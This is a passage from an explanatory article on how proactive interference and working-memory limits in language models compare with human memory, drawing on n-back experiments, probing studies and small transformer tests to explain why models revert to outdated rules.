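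Newer models may not show this steady decline. In the dialogues that Guo and colleagues built, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors with up to 256 old values, though they had to report only one current value.

### A limit that training can remove

Szmalec and colleagues used the n-back task, in which people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In the 2-back version, the second K in the series K, P, K is a match. People do worse as N increases, and they often mistake a lure for a match. A lure is a letter that matches one a nearby but wrong number of places earlier.

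*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a varied set of pretrained models did worse on working memory tasks as the memory load grew, and that recent items biased their answers, as happens in people. Models that did better on these tasks also did better on standard benchmarks, much as people with better working memory tend to score higher on intelligence tests.

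Xiong and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network behind these models, with only two layers, and it learned to solve the tasks perfectly. Pretrained models have many more layers, so the network's general design can't explain their errors. They evidently don't learn a reliable solution from ordinary text.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, studied 15 pretrained models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. In the 2-back task, the models typically answered "match" to 79 per cent of lures next to the correct position, compared with 4 per cent of other letters that didn't match. Yet a linear probe on the models' internal activity distinguished lures from true matches almost perfectly. When the models missed a true match, their most important attention operations usually still gave the right letter at least as much attention as its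 neighbours.

Gong then tried two repairs and measured their effect on sensitivity, the distance between a model's responses to matches and to non-matches, in standard deviations. Sharpening the attention raised sensitivity by only 0.05 in the median case. Halving the information about which letter stood at each of the other positions raised it by 0.60. The models had found the right letter, but the other letters interfered with their use of it.

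This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the routing experiment, in which Guo and colleagues greatly improved accuracy by changing attention. Their routing pointed the model to a value that a program had already found, whereas Gong only made the existing attention more concentrated. The n-back task also requires the model to compare two letters rather than just copy an updated value.

Gong's own small networks confirm that the limit isn't built into transformers. A network with one attention layer got worse as N grew from 1 to 6, but a two-layer network with a precise code for position didn't. The first layer can bring the earlier letter to the current position, and the second can compare it with the current letter. Two-layer networks without a precise position code failed at every N.

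These results weaken the suggestion in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* that resistance to proactive interference is a fixed property of the architecture. But they don't show that it would be easy to train a general-purpose model to resist interference. Gong's networks learned a single task with 24-letter sequences, and could ignore anything that didn't help with it. A chatbot has to keep old values usable, because a user may ask for them next. The n-back task is also an imperfect test of proactive interference, because a lure may come before or after the right letter.

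### How differences in memory affect the predictions

People and models store information in very different ways, even when they make similar errors. Some predictions based on human memory depend on features that models lack.

*Old text stays fully visible.* A person who has moved on to a second list can no longer see the first, and being told to forget it makes it even harder to recall. In a prompt, the old lines remain, and the model can attend to them for every token it writes. This undermines prediction 7, that telling a model to disregard the old rule helps. The instruction adds text that competes with the old lines but leaves them just as available, which may be one reason such instructions had so little effect in Wang and Sun's tests.

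Prediction 3 is also less surprising for prompts because their text stays visible to the model. Tulving and Pearlstone needed an experiment to show that forgotten words were still in memory, but a value in a prompt is plainly still there. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* likewise notes that models preserve their input but could still face strong limits when they have to manipulate it. It is more informative to test whether the model has identified which value is current, and the probes of Guo and colleagues suggest it often has.

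*A model's weights don't change between uses*, so time alone can't cause spontaneous recovery, and that part of the human basis for prediction 5 doesn't apply to models. If a coding assistant goes back to using `applymap` after a month, the company may have replaced the model, or the assistant may have retrieved an old note.

Because their weights are fixed, models don't improve with practice as people do over dozens of Brown-Peterson trials. Fixed weights also let researchers ask a model two questions in exactly the same state. With people, answering the first question changes what they remember when they hear the second.

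*A model has no dated record of when it learned a rule.* Training may leave some trace of order in the weights. By contrast, someone who has just studied two lists usually knows which came second, at least for a while. Developers also normally shuffle pretraining text, so a model may train on a script from 2024 before one from 2014.

This limits prediction 4, that models revert less when the new material is different in kind. People can use when they learned something as a cue, even if the old and new material look alike. For a rule in the weights, the cue has to be in the training text itself, such as a pandas version number at the top of each script, and it has to appear again in the prompt when someone uses the model. Rules within a prompt are less of a problem because the model represents the order of the text it is reading.

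*Developers can copy, reset or retrain a model.* A developer with a copy of a model saved before it learned an old rule can start again from that copy, whereas a person who has typed `applymap` for ten years can't go back to before they learned it. Prediction 1, that a better-learned old rule causes more reversion, may still be true of a given model, but the developer doesn't have to keep that model. If the old rule comes from pretraining, starting again takes a lot of compute, and removing every script that uses `applymap` would also remove much of what the model could learn about working with tables. Going back takes little compute if the rule was learned in fine-tuning. A developer can also return to a saved copy if later training makes the old rule return, as in prediction 5.

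A researcher can train two copies of a small model on the same text, except that only one sees the old rule, and then teach both the new rule. Any difference in how well they learn and keep the new rule would come from the old rule. Researchers can't run this experiment on people because they can't remove what people learned before entering the laboratory.
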